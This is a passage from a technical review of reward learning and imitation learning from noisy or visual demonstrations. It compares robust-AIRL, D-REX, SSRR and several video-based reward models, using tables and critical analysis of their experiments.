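A small dynamics variance also slows the sampler down. Suppose the true position barely changes between steps, and the trajectory simulated from the policy starts one unit away from the readings. With the variances above, each guess gives a weight of 100 to each of its two neighbouring states and 20 to the reading. Each pass therefore closes one eleventh of the gap, and about 15 per cent remains after 20 passes. If the dynamics had a variance of 0.001, 82 per cent would remain. The sampled demonstrations would then look much like the learner's own behaviour, and the discriminator is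 supposed to tell the two apart.

A single bell curve also describes some policies poorly. If a robot pushes hard left half the time and hard right the other half, the fitted curve peaks at not pushing. Arora recognises this limitation and suggests a mixture of several curves.

### Patrol and Mountain Car

The first test used the patrol task with 124 states. The learner misread forward moves as left turns, and right turns as forward moves, each with 5 per cent probability. These errors made AIRL's behaviour accuracy nearly 20 per cent lower than with clean data, averaged over the last 15 of about 35 sessions. Robust-AIRL recovered much of the loss. The learner then tried to reach its goal without the patroller seeing it.

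| Method, with noisy input | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AIRL | 45–53% |
| Robust-AIRL | 59–66% |

These intervals look too narrow. Arora describes the success rate as an average over 10 blocks of 10 runs, but also mentions averaging over 20 attempts. With 100 runs, the interval around a rate near 50 per cent should extend about 10 points either way, not four. The gap between the methods would then be borderline statistically significant.

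It is also surprising that a 5 per cent error rate did so much damage, because if the patroller always takes the same action in a given state, that action will still be by far the most common one in the record. Perhaps the discriminator learned to spot impossible steps, such as a "left turn" that moves the patroller forward a cell. Robust-AIRL would remove most of these steps because they violate the dynamics.

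The second test used Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. A quarter of the position readings were off by 0.018, on a track 1.8 long. The error was to the right when the car accelerated right, and to the left otherwise. AIRL's behaviour accuracy fell by about 22 per cent, and robust-AIRL restored it nearly to its level with clean data.

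The sampler probably did this by averaging over many random points within grid cells, which made the discriminator ignore small differences in position, including the shift. It is very unlikely to have located the car more precisely, because it used the grid method with 10 intervals per dimension, so each cell covered 0.18 of the track. Even if it always chose the right cell, a random point inside that cell would be about 0.06 from the true position on average, more than three times the error it was meant to correct. Rounding every position to the nearest cell might have the same effect without a sensor model, but Arora didn't test this.

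### A rival that grades the noise

The main competitor to robust-AIRL treats noise as a lack of skill. It builds on D-REX, a method designed to outperform a mediocre demonstrator (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*). D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs that policy with random actions mixed in at several rates and records the trajectories. Since more randomness should mean worse performance, D-REX ranks the trajectories from least to most random and trains a reward network to reproduce the ranking. Finally, it trains a new policy on that reward.

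The network learns from the ranking which changes are improvements. If a feature becomes rarer as the randomness increases, the demonstrator probably wanted it, and if it is equally common at every level, it probably doesn't matter. D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot tasks and Atari games, counting the best of three training runs in each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the demonstration scored 188 and D-REX scored 973.

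Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that a ranking discards information about how far apart the trajectories are. They prove that with three noise levels, D-REX's training rule puts the middle trajectory's reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the middle trajectory's policy acted randomly 1 per cent of the time or 50 per cent.

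Their own method, *SSRR*, estimates how quickly performance falls. It starts by running AIRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds different amounts of randomness $\eta$ to the policy, scores the trajectories with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + \exp\left(-k(\eta - x_0)\right)} + y_0.$$

SSRR then trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward matches the height of the curve at its noise level. AIRL's rough reward can be unreliable for behaviour unlike the policy's own, so Chen and colleagues also add randomness to the policy during AIRL training, a version they call *Noisy-AIRL*.

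In five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, the curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2 per cent for the relationship that D-REX assumes. On three simulated robots, SSRR's policies scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX's. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which requires knowing the true reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also questions the assumption that more noise always means worse performance, which may fail in more complex tasks.

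Neither D-REX nor SSRR models a sensor. The noise they add changes what the simulated robot does, whereas perception noise changes only the record of the demonstration. Brown and colleagues' guarantee of beating the demonstrator also requires the demonstrator to be far enough below optimal, so it doesn't apply to a perfect sorter seen through a faulty camera.

SSRR may still cope with some sensor errors. In the two-option example, the record shows the better option 66 per cent of the time, and added randomness moves this towards 50 per cent. A reward that falls as behaviour becomes more random will therefore favour the better option. A policy trained on it could choose that option every time, even though the learner doesn't know that the sensor errs 30 per cent of the time. However, SSRR can't recover the strength of the preference, because the record alone doesn't separate sensor errors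 from the demonstrator's choices.

Sensor errors that consistently go in one direction are more dangerous. In the earlier onion example, the camera missed blemishes, so the sorter seemed to bin 24 of the 44 good-looking onions, or 55 per cent. Added randomness would also lower that rate towards 50 per cent, so SSRR could learn to treat binning good-looking onions as a sign of skill and bin all of them.

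### Returns and correlations on three simulated robots

Arora compared the methods on three simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and HalfCheetah. The noise had a variance of 0.05, so a typical error in a joint angle would be about 13 degrees. Robust-AIRL used the Gaussian sampler, and SSRR used Noisy-AIRL. The first table gives the average total reward per episode, measured with the true reward function.

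| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,810 | 2,700 | 2,507 |
| AIRL, clean input | 2,130 | 2,204 | 2,251 |
| AIRL, noisy input | 702 | 848 | 750 |
| Robust-AIRL, noisy input | 1,810 | 1,390 | 1,662 |
| SSRR, noisy input | 2,050 | 1,932 | 1,555 |

Noise reduced AIRL's return by about two thirds. Robust-AIRL recovered 78 per cent of that loss on Hopper, 40 per cent on Walker2D and 61 per cent on HalfCheetah. SSRR did better on Hopper and Walker2D, and slightly worse on HalfCheetah.

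The second table gives the correlation between the learned reward and the true one across state-action pairs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, clean input | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AIRL, noisy input | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Robust-AIRL, noisy input | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| SSRR, noisy input | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Here robust-AIRL beats SSRR on all three robots. According to Arora, this is because SSRR is designed to learn a reward that leads to better performance than the demonstrations, while robust-AIRL is designed to learn the demonstrator's own reward. That fits the two-option example, in which SSRR correctly learns which option the demonstrator prefers but not how strongly.

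But correlation is a poor guide to how useful a reward is. Noise lowered AIRL's correlation only to about 0.86, but its return collapsed. On Hopper, SSRR had the lowest correlation of the four learners but the second-highest return. A reward can match the true one on most state-action pairs and still be wrong on the few that a policy learns to exploit, as in the feeding task, where the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

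The correlations may also rest on very little data. Arora reports p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. For correlations this high, a standard test gives p-values in that range with only about four to eight data points, and would give far smaller ones with thousands of state-action pairs. With five points, an observed correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.99. The consistent ordering across the three robots is some evidence in robust-AIRL's favour, but three is a small sample.

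Robust-AIRL also had an advantage that SSRR lacked, because Arora generated the errors with the same Gaussian noise model that the sampler used to correct them. The experiment therefore shows how the method performs when its sensor model is exactly right. Arora didn't vary the assumed variance or add a constant offset. The noise may also have affected more than the record. Arora writes that it corrupted the expert's motion and suggests that it made the hopper hop higher, which errors in a recording couldn't do.

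A simpler baseline would have been to clean the record once and then run ordinary AIRL. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they taught a robot arm to play table tennis. Two cameras tracked the ball, and an extended Kalman filter combined their readings with predictions from the ball's dynamics, weighting each by its reliability, much as in the worked example above. If filtering first worked as well as robust-AIRL, the learner would still need a sensor model but wouldn't need to resample the demonstrations throughout training.

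### The recorded onion sorter

Arora's last test used video of a person sorting onions. In this version of the task, the state had 64 dimensions and included the positions of the hand, the onions and the bin. Each action was a change in the hand's position. Arora added artificial noise with a variance of 0.01 to the recorded data.

Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so Arora scored each method with the reward that method had learned. The error is based on the gap between the average values of the clean demonstrations and the learned policy.

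| Method | Value of demonstrations | Value of learned policy | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, clean input | 0.907 | 0.726 | 0.181 | 0.199 |
| AIRL, noisy input | 0.889 | 0.625 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
| Robust-AIRL, noisy input | 0.843 | 0.637 | 0.206 | 0.243 |

The errors in the table are the gap divided by the value of the demonstrations. The printed formula instead divides by the value of the learned policy and subtracts in the opposite order, which would make every error negative.

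A bigger problem is that each row uses a different reward function, so the rows don't share a scale. Robust-AIRL narrowed the gap in value between the demonstrations and the policy from 0.264 to 0.206, but about four fifths of that change came from its reward giving the demonstrations a lower value, and the rest from a higher value for the policy. A reward network that gave every state the same reward would have a gap of zero despite learning nothing about the task. The results don't include how many onions the learned policy would sort correctly, so they are weak evidence of whether robust-AIRL inferred the sorter's reward more accurately.

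### Learning the sensor model as well

Arora proposes removing the remaining requirement by using RIMEO, which estimates a sensor's error rates from a classifier's confidence scores, to supply the observation model. Robust-AIRL would then use that model to clean the demonstrations and learn a reward without hand-made features.

The two methods would be easiest to combine in small tasks like the 22-state version of onion sorting. Someone would still have to supply the dynamics and list the observation features, such as whether the onion is blemished. The continuous tasks are harder, because RIMEO handles only yes-or-no features and the Gaussian sampler needs a variance for each measurement. For a joint sensor, it may be simpler to measure the variance directly. If the errors are independent, 100 readings from a stationary robot will usually give the variance to within about 28 per cent.

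Errors in RIMEO's estimates would also cause errors in the reward. In the earlier example with eight features, maximum entropy estimated an error rate of about 13 per cent for features whose true rate was 30 per cent. The same underestimate in the two-option example would give a difference of about 0.9, only a little better than with no correction.

Combining the methods could make some mistakes harder to prevent. Arora and colleagues give each observation feature the same reliability everywhere, so RIMEO couldn't account for the glare in the earlier example, which hid blemishes only on the left side of the table. The reward network would then tend to fit the effects of the glare as if they were the sorter's preferences.

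The closest later work appears to be Shrestha's (2025) master's thesis, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, supervised by Bikramjit Banerjee, who also worked on RIMEO. Shrestha confirms that noise in the demonstrations harms AIRL. He or she treats reward learning from noisy input as a single likelihood problem and solves it by combining AIRL with two existing techniques for learning hidden representations of a sequence. In four simulated tasks, these methods helped AIRL learn the reward but were less effective at reproducing the expert's behaviour. Robust-AIRL showed a similar pattern on the three simulated robots, where its reward correlations recovered almost to their clean-data level but its returns did not.

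## Do methods that learn directly from images and video escape the problem?

A learner that works directly on images needs no recognition network to label states and actions, so it has no wrong labels to learn from. But it can still miss information. For example, if the blemish on a bad onion is blurred or faces away from the camera, the onion looks like a good one.

Some image-based methods compress images into a learned state and use it to imitate the demonstrator. Others train a model on many videos to score how well a task is going.

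### Learning the state from the images

V-MAIL, which Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, learns a *latent state* $z_t$, a short list of numbers that summarises the images so far. An *encoder* $q$ estimates it from the current image $x_t$, the previous latent state and the previous action. A dynamics model $\hat T$ predicts it without the current image, and a *decoder* $\hat U$ gives the probability of each image for a given latent state. The learner trains all three by maximising

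$$\mathbb{E}_q \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \underbrace{\log \hat U(x_t \mid z_t)}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid x_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \,\big\|\, \hat T(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)}_{\text{surprise}} \Big].$$

The first term favours latent states from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's estimate and the dynamics model's prediction, so it penalises any information that the dynamics model could not predict. The decoder is a learned observation model that can be fitted without measuring the camera's error rates.

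V-MAIL then trains a discriminator $D$ to tell the demonstrator's latent states and actions from those of the learner's policy $\pi$, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(z,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}[\log(1 - D(z,a))].$$

The second average comes from running the policy inside the learned model, which saves real practice. The policy itself maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k \log D(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^K V(z_{t+K})\right],$$

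where $V$ estimates the value of everything after the first $K$ steps.

With 10 demonstrations per task, V-MAIL came close to the demonstrator's performance on four of five simulated tasks. But once the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, the discriminator $D$ outputs one half everywhere, as in AIRL, so $\log D$ is the same for every action. V-MAIL's discriminator lacks the policy term that lets AIRL recover a reward, so V-MAIL can imitate well without learning a usable reward.

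### What the latent state means

The objective doesn't determine what any particular number in $z$ means. If someone scrambled the numbers by a reversible rule and adjusted the networks to match, every term in the objective would keep its value. No number has to stand for "blemished", so a designer can't look up how often the camera gets blemishes wrong.

The objective determines which information is worth keeping. Suppose the images have 64 by 64 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the decoder models pixel errors as Gaussian with a variance of 1. Half the onions have a blemish that darkens 9 pixels by 0.3. A latent state that omits blemishes can only predict the average, so each of those pixels is off by 0.15. This lowers the objective by $9 \times 0.15^2/2$, or 0.10, per frame through the reconstruction term. Recording the blemish lowers the objective by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, through the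 second term, but only once, because the dynamics model can then carry the information forward. Leaving the blemish out therefore gives a higher objective unless the blemish is visible for at least seven frames.

Now suppose a lamp brightens the whole image by 0.1 half the time. Ignoring the lamp costs 5.1 per frame, about fifty times as much as ignoring the blemish. The encoder could therefore keep the lighting and lose the one property the sorter cares about. (A smaller assumed pixel variance would make both worth more.)

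V-MAIL's theory also assumes that, once the learner knows $z$, the demonstrator's action gives no further information about the true state. Rafailov and colleagues consider this benign because it excludes only demonstrators with access to the ground truth. A person sorting onions in front of a faulty camera has that access. In the earlier batch of 100 onions, 44 looked good on camera, and the sorter binned the 24 of those that had hidden blemishes. The probability that a good-looking onion is blemished therefore rises from 55 per cent to 100 per cent once the sorter bins it.

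A learner that matched this sorter perfectly in latent space would also bin 24 of the 44. But it couldn't tell which 24, so it would get about half of the 44 wrong.

The latent state can help when the blemish is visible in some frame, because the state can carry that information into later frames. But V-MAIL's encoder uses only current and past images, so it can't correct an earlier state if the blemish comes into view after the sorter has decided. By contrast, the Gibbs sampler in Robust IRL uses both earlier and later evidence.

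### Imitation without a decoder

Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, drop the decoder and no longer need the demonstrator's actions. Their method, LAIfO, encodes the last few frames into $z$, and its discriminator compares pairs of successive latent states, $D(z,z')$. The encoder learns only by helping a value function $Q$ to minimise

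$$\Big(Q(z,a) - \big[D(z,z') + \gamma\, \bar Q(z',a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$, and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The latent state therefore keeps whatever helps to predict future reward, but that reward comes from a discriminator that itself depends on the latent state. An encoder that gave every image the same $z$ would bring this loss to zero, because the reward and the value would both be constant.

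LAIfO avoided such a collapse in practice. On a simulated running task, it scored 612 with one demonstration and 621 with 100, while the demonstrator scored 640. On a four-legged walking task, it scored only 594, while the demonstrator scored 970.

The newest method of this kind is MPAIL2, from Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. Its encoder and dynamics model learn together to predict future latent states, and the training procedure holds the targets fixed at each update to discourage collapse. The reward $r$ maximises

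$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[r(z,z')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{past behaviour}}[r(z,z')] - \beta \times \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty limits how steeply the reward can change. Because the comparison includes all the learner's past behaviour, the reward is less likely to flatten out as the policy improves.

On a real robot arm, MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, without pre-training, a hand-designed reward or a record of the demonstrator's actions. The best saved version from each of three runs succeeded 82 per cent of the time on average, and the final versions averaged 68 per cent. A policy that copied the demonstrator's recorded actions succeeded 12 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues treat the robot's observations as the state, so the method has no separate model of camera error.

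### Measuring progress by the clock

Video reward models usually answer a different question: how far has the task got? To train *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) take two frames $u$ and $v$ from a demonstration of $T$ frames and ask a network to predict

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}.$$

The reward for each step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it. Training includes frame pairs in reverse order, so the network learns to give negative scores when a task goes backward.

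TimeRewarder learned from 100 videos for each of ten simulated manipulation tasks. After 200,000 steps of practice, robots trained with its reward succeeded almost every time on nine of the tasks. Its reward worked better than the simulator's hand-designed step-by-step reward on nine tasks. In these tests, the robots also received a signal when they succeeded.

This score is not an inferred preference. Suppose someone films each choice in the two-option example as a separate video. The distance from the first frame to the last is 1 for either option, so the training targets don't reflect that the demonstrator picks one option nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the demonstrator tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. That assumption suits opening a drawer, but a video of a good onion going into the bin shows as much progress as one of a blemished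 onion going in.

Blur can't corrupt the training labels, because they come from the frame numbers, but it can make different moments look alike. The network then predicts the average of their labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that passes the same point on its way to a drawer and again on its way back, with four steps left the first time and one the second. A network that sees single frames predicts 2.5 both times. They suggest using several past frames, which would help with blur or occlusion only if one of those frames showed the difference.

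### Scoring attempts with a vision-language model

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models that take a video of an attempt and a written instruction, and score the attempt from 1 to 5. The instruction supplies the goal, so the model doesn't have to infer what a demonstrator wanted. Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues make artificial ones by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting the video short. This gives them 45,072 training examples.

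On 2,831 human-checked examples, the larger model's average error was 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini, the best of the other 2025 models listed, averaged 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 0.906. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Lee and colleagues then used the scores to improve a real robot's policy, with 20 test trials per result.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
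|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

A video reward model also scores the robot's own attempts, so camera errors can distort the reward during practice even if the training videos were perfect. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures. If the robot succeeds 5 per cent of the time, as it did at first on the toy task, about two thirds of the attempts labelled as successes will be failures.

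Recognition errors can enter the training data too. Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe the videos and check the artificial examples, so the labels may contain that model's systematic errors.

### Predicting how objects should move

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, object to measuring progress by time because people pause and get distracted. If a 10-second task includes a 10-second interruption near the end, a frame 4 seconds in counts as 20 per cent progress instead of 40, although nothing about that moment has changed.

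Their model learns from first-person videos of people in kitchens. Given an image and a set of points on the relevant objects, it predicts where each point will move next. The robot earns more reward when the points move in a direction closer to the prediction, and no reward when they move in the opposite direction.

This brings back the recognition step, because separate networks find the object, outline it, follow the outline and track the points. Verghese and Atkeson subtract the average background movement to correct for a moving camera. If more than 30 per cent of an object's points disappear from view, the software chooses new ones. Removing the object outlines made the reward noisier and the robot slower to learn.

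The method was compared with VIP, which scores an image by its learned distance from a picture of the goal. Each robot started with a policy trained on 10 demonstrations, then practised for 100 attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | VIP | Motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

False positives probably explain much of VIP's decline. In one attempt, the robot missed the microwave handle but pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, while motion prediction gave none because the microwave hadn't moved. In one cloth-folding run, VIP led the robot to move its gripper straight to the final position without picking up the cloth.

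The motion reward isn't the demonstrator's reward either. It originally ranged from 0 to 1, and the robot learned to keep moving the objects and avoid finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt and it would receive no more reward. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, which they learned to do from watching the robot, not from the human videos.

### Damaged demonstrations and damaged views

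Liu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of perception noise, which would require blurring or covering parts of the demonstrations while leaving the robot's own view alone. Their closest experiment used 20 videos of people for each of three tasks, filmed from fixed or changing viewpoints, plus one video of the simulated robot. Combining the human and robot videos worked much better than using either alone. This shows that the method can use demonstrations with a different body and background, but the human videos were clear.

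Verghese and Atkeson's kitchen videos include natural occlusion and camera movement, but they did not vary the amount of either, so the effect of each is unknown. Rafailov and colleagues did not test noise in their main experiments, although they warn that training on image prediction might make V-MAIL vulnerable to adversarial changes to the images. Giammarino and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for LAIfO, but assumed that the same kind of camera films both the demonstrator and the learner.

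Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis relax that assumption in a later paper, *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024). Their method, C-LAIfO, allows the lighting or background to differ between the demonstrations and the learner's view. It randomly alters each sequence of images and trains the encoder to give the altered versions similar latent states. It performed better than earlier methods under these mismatches. But the designer has to choose alterations that suit the expected mismatch, which again requires some knowledge of the sensor. If the designer randomises colours to cope with changing light, the encoder may also learn to ignore a brown patch on an onion.

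*ProgAgent*, a progress model from Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), does not supply the missing test. The abstract mentions real robots that learned from noisy human demonstrations, and the introduction adds that half the data involved failures, but the paper reports only simulated experiments and lists the move to physical robots as an open challenge. In any case, failed demonstrations would test how the model handles the demonstrator's mistakes rather than noise in the camera images.

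Most evidence about the robot's own view concerns unfamiliar scenes. RoboReward's error on one dataset of two-armed robots was 1.394 points, more than twice its average. The robot, scene and camera angle all change between datasets, so it is unclear which caused the larger error. ProgAgent tries to prevent false positives by pulling its scores for the learner's own attempts toward zero and giving them high uncertainty. Removing this step substantially lowered the success rate in simulation. But the step could also lower the scores of good attempts, since it applies to all the learner's behaviour.

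Neither Liu and colleagues nor Verghese and Atkeson blurred or covered the robot's camera during practice. Doing so would show whether false positives come from unfamiliar behaviour or from poor images.

### How much data these methods need

The onion-sorting learners used far less data than most of the image-based ones.

| Method | Demonstrations | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| RIMEO, simulated onions | 20 trajectories of three steps | None |
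| Marginal MAP, onions | 12 human demonstrations | None |
| V-MAIL, car racing | 10 | About 200,000 steps |
| LAIfO, running task | 1 to 100 | 1 million frames |
| TimeRewarder | 100 videos per task | 200,000 steps |
| Motion prediction | 10 robot demonstrations, plus human videos | 100 attempts, about 15,000 steps |
| RoboReward 8B | 45,072 scored examples across many tasks | 6,000 steps per task |

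The onion learners needed no practice because they were given the dynamics, along with hand-made states and reward features and a trained recognition network.

V-MAIL and LAIfO can work with few demonstrations partly because their encoders also learn from images of the learner's own practice. In those experiments, the demonstrator and the learner had the same simulated body. A robot arm practising at an onion table would produce thousands of images of itself but none of a human hand, so its encoder would still have to learn what a person's movements look like from a dozen short recordings.
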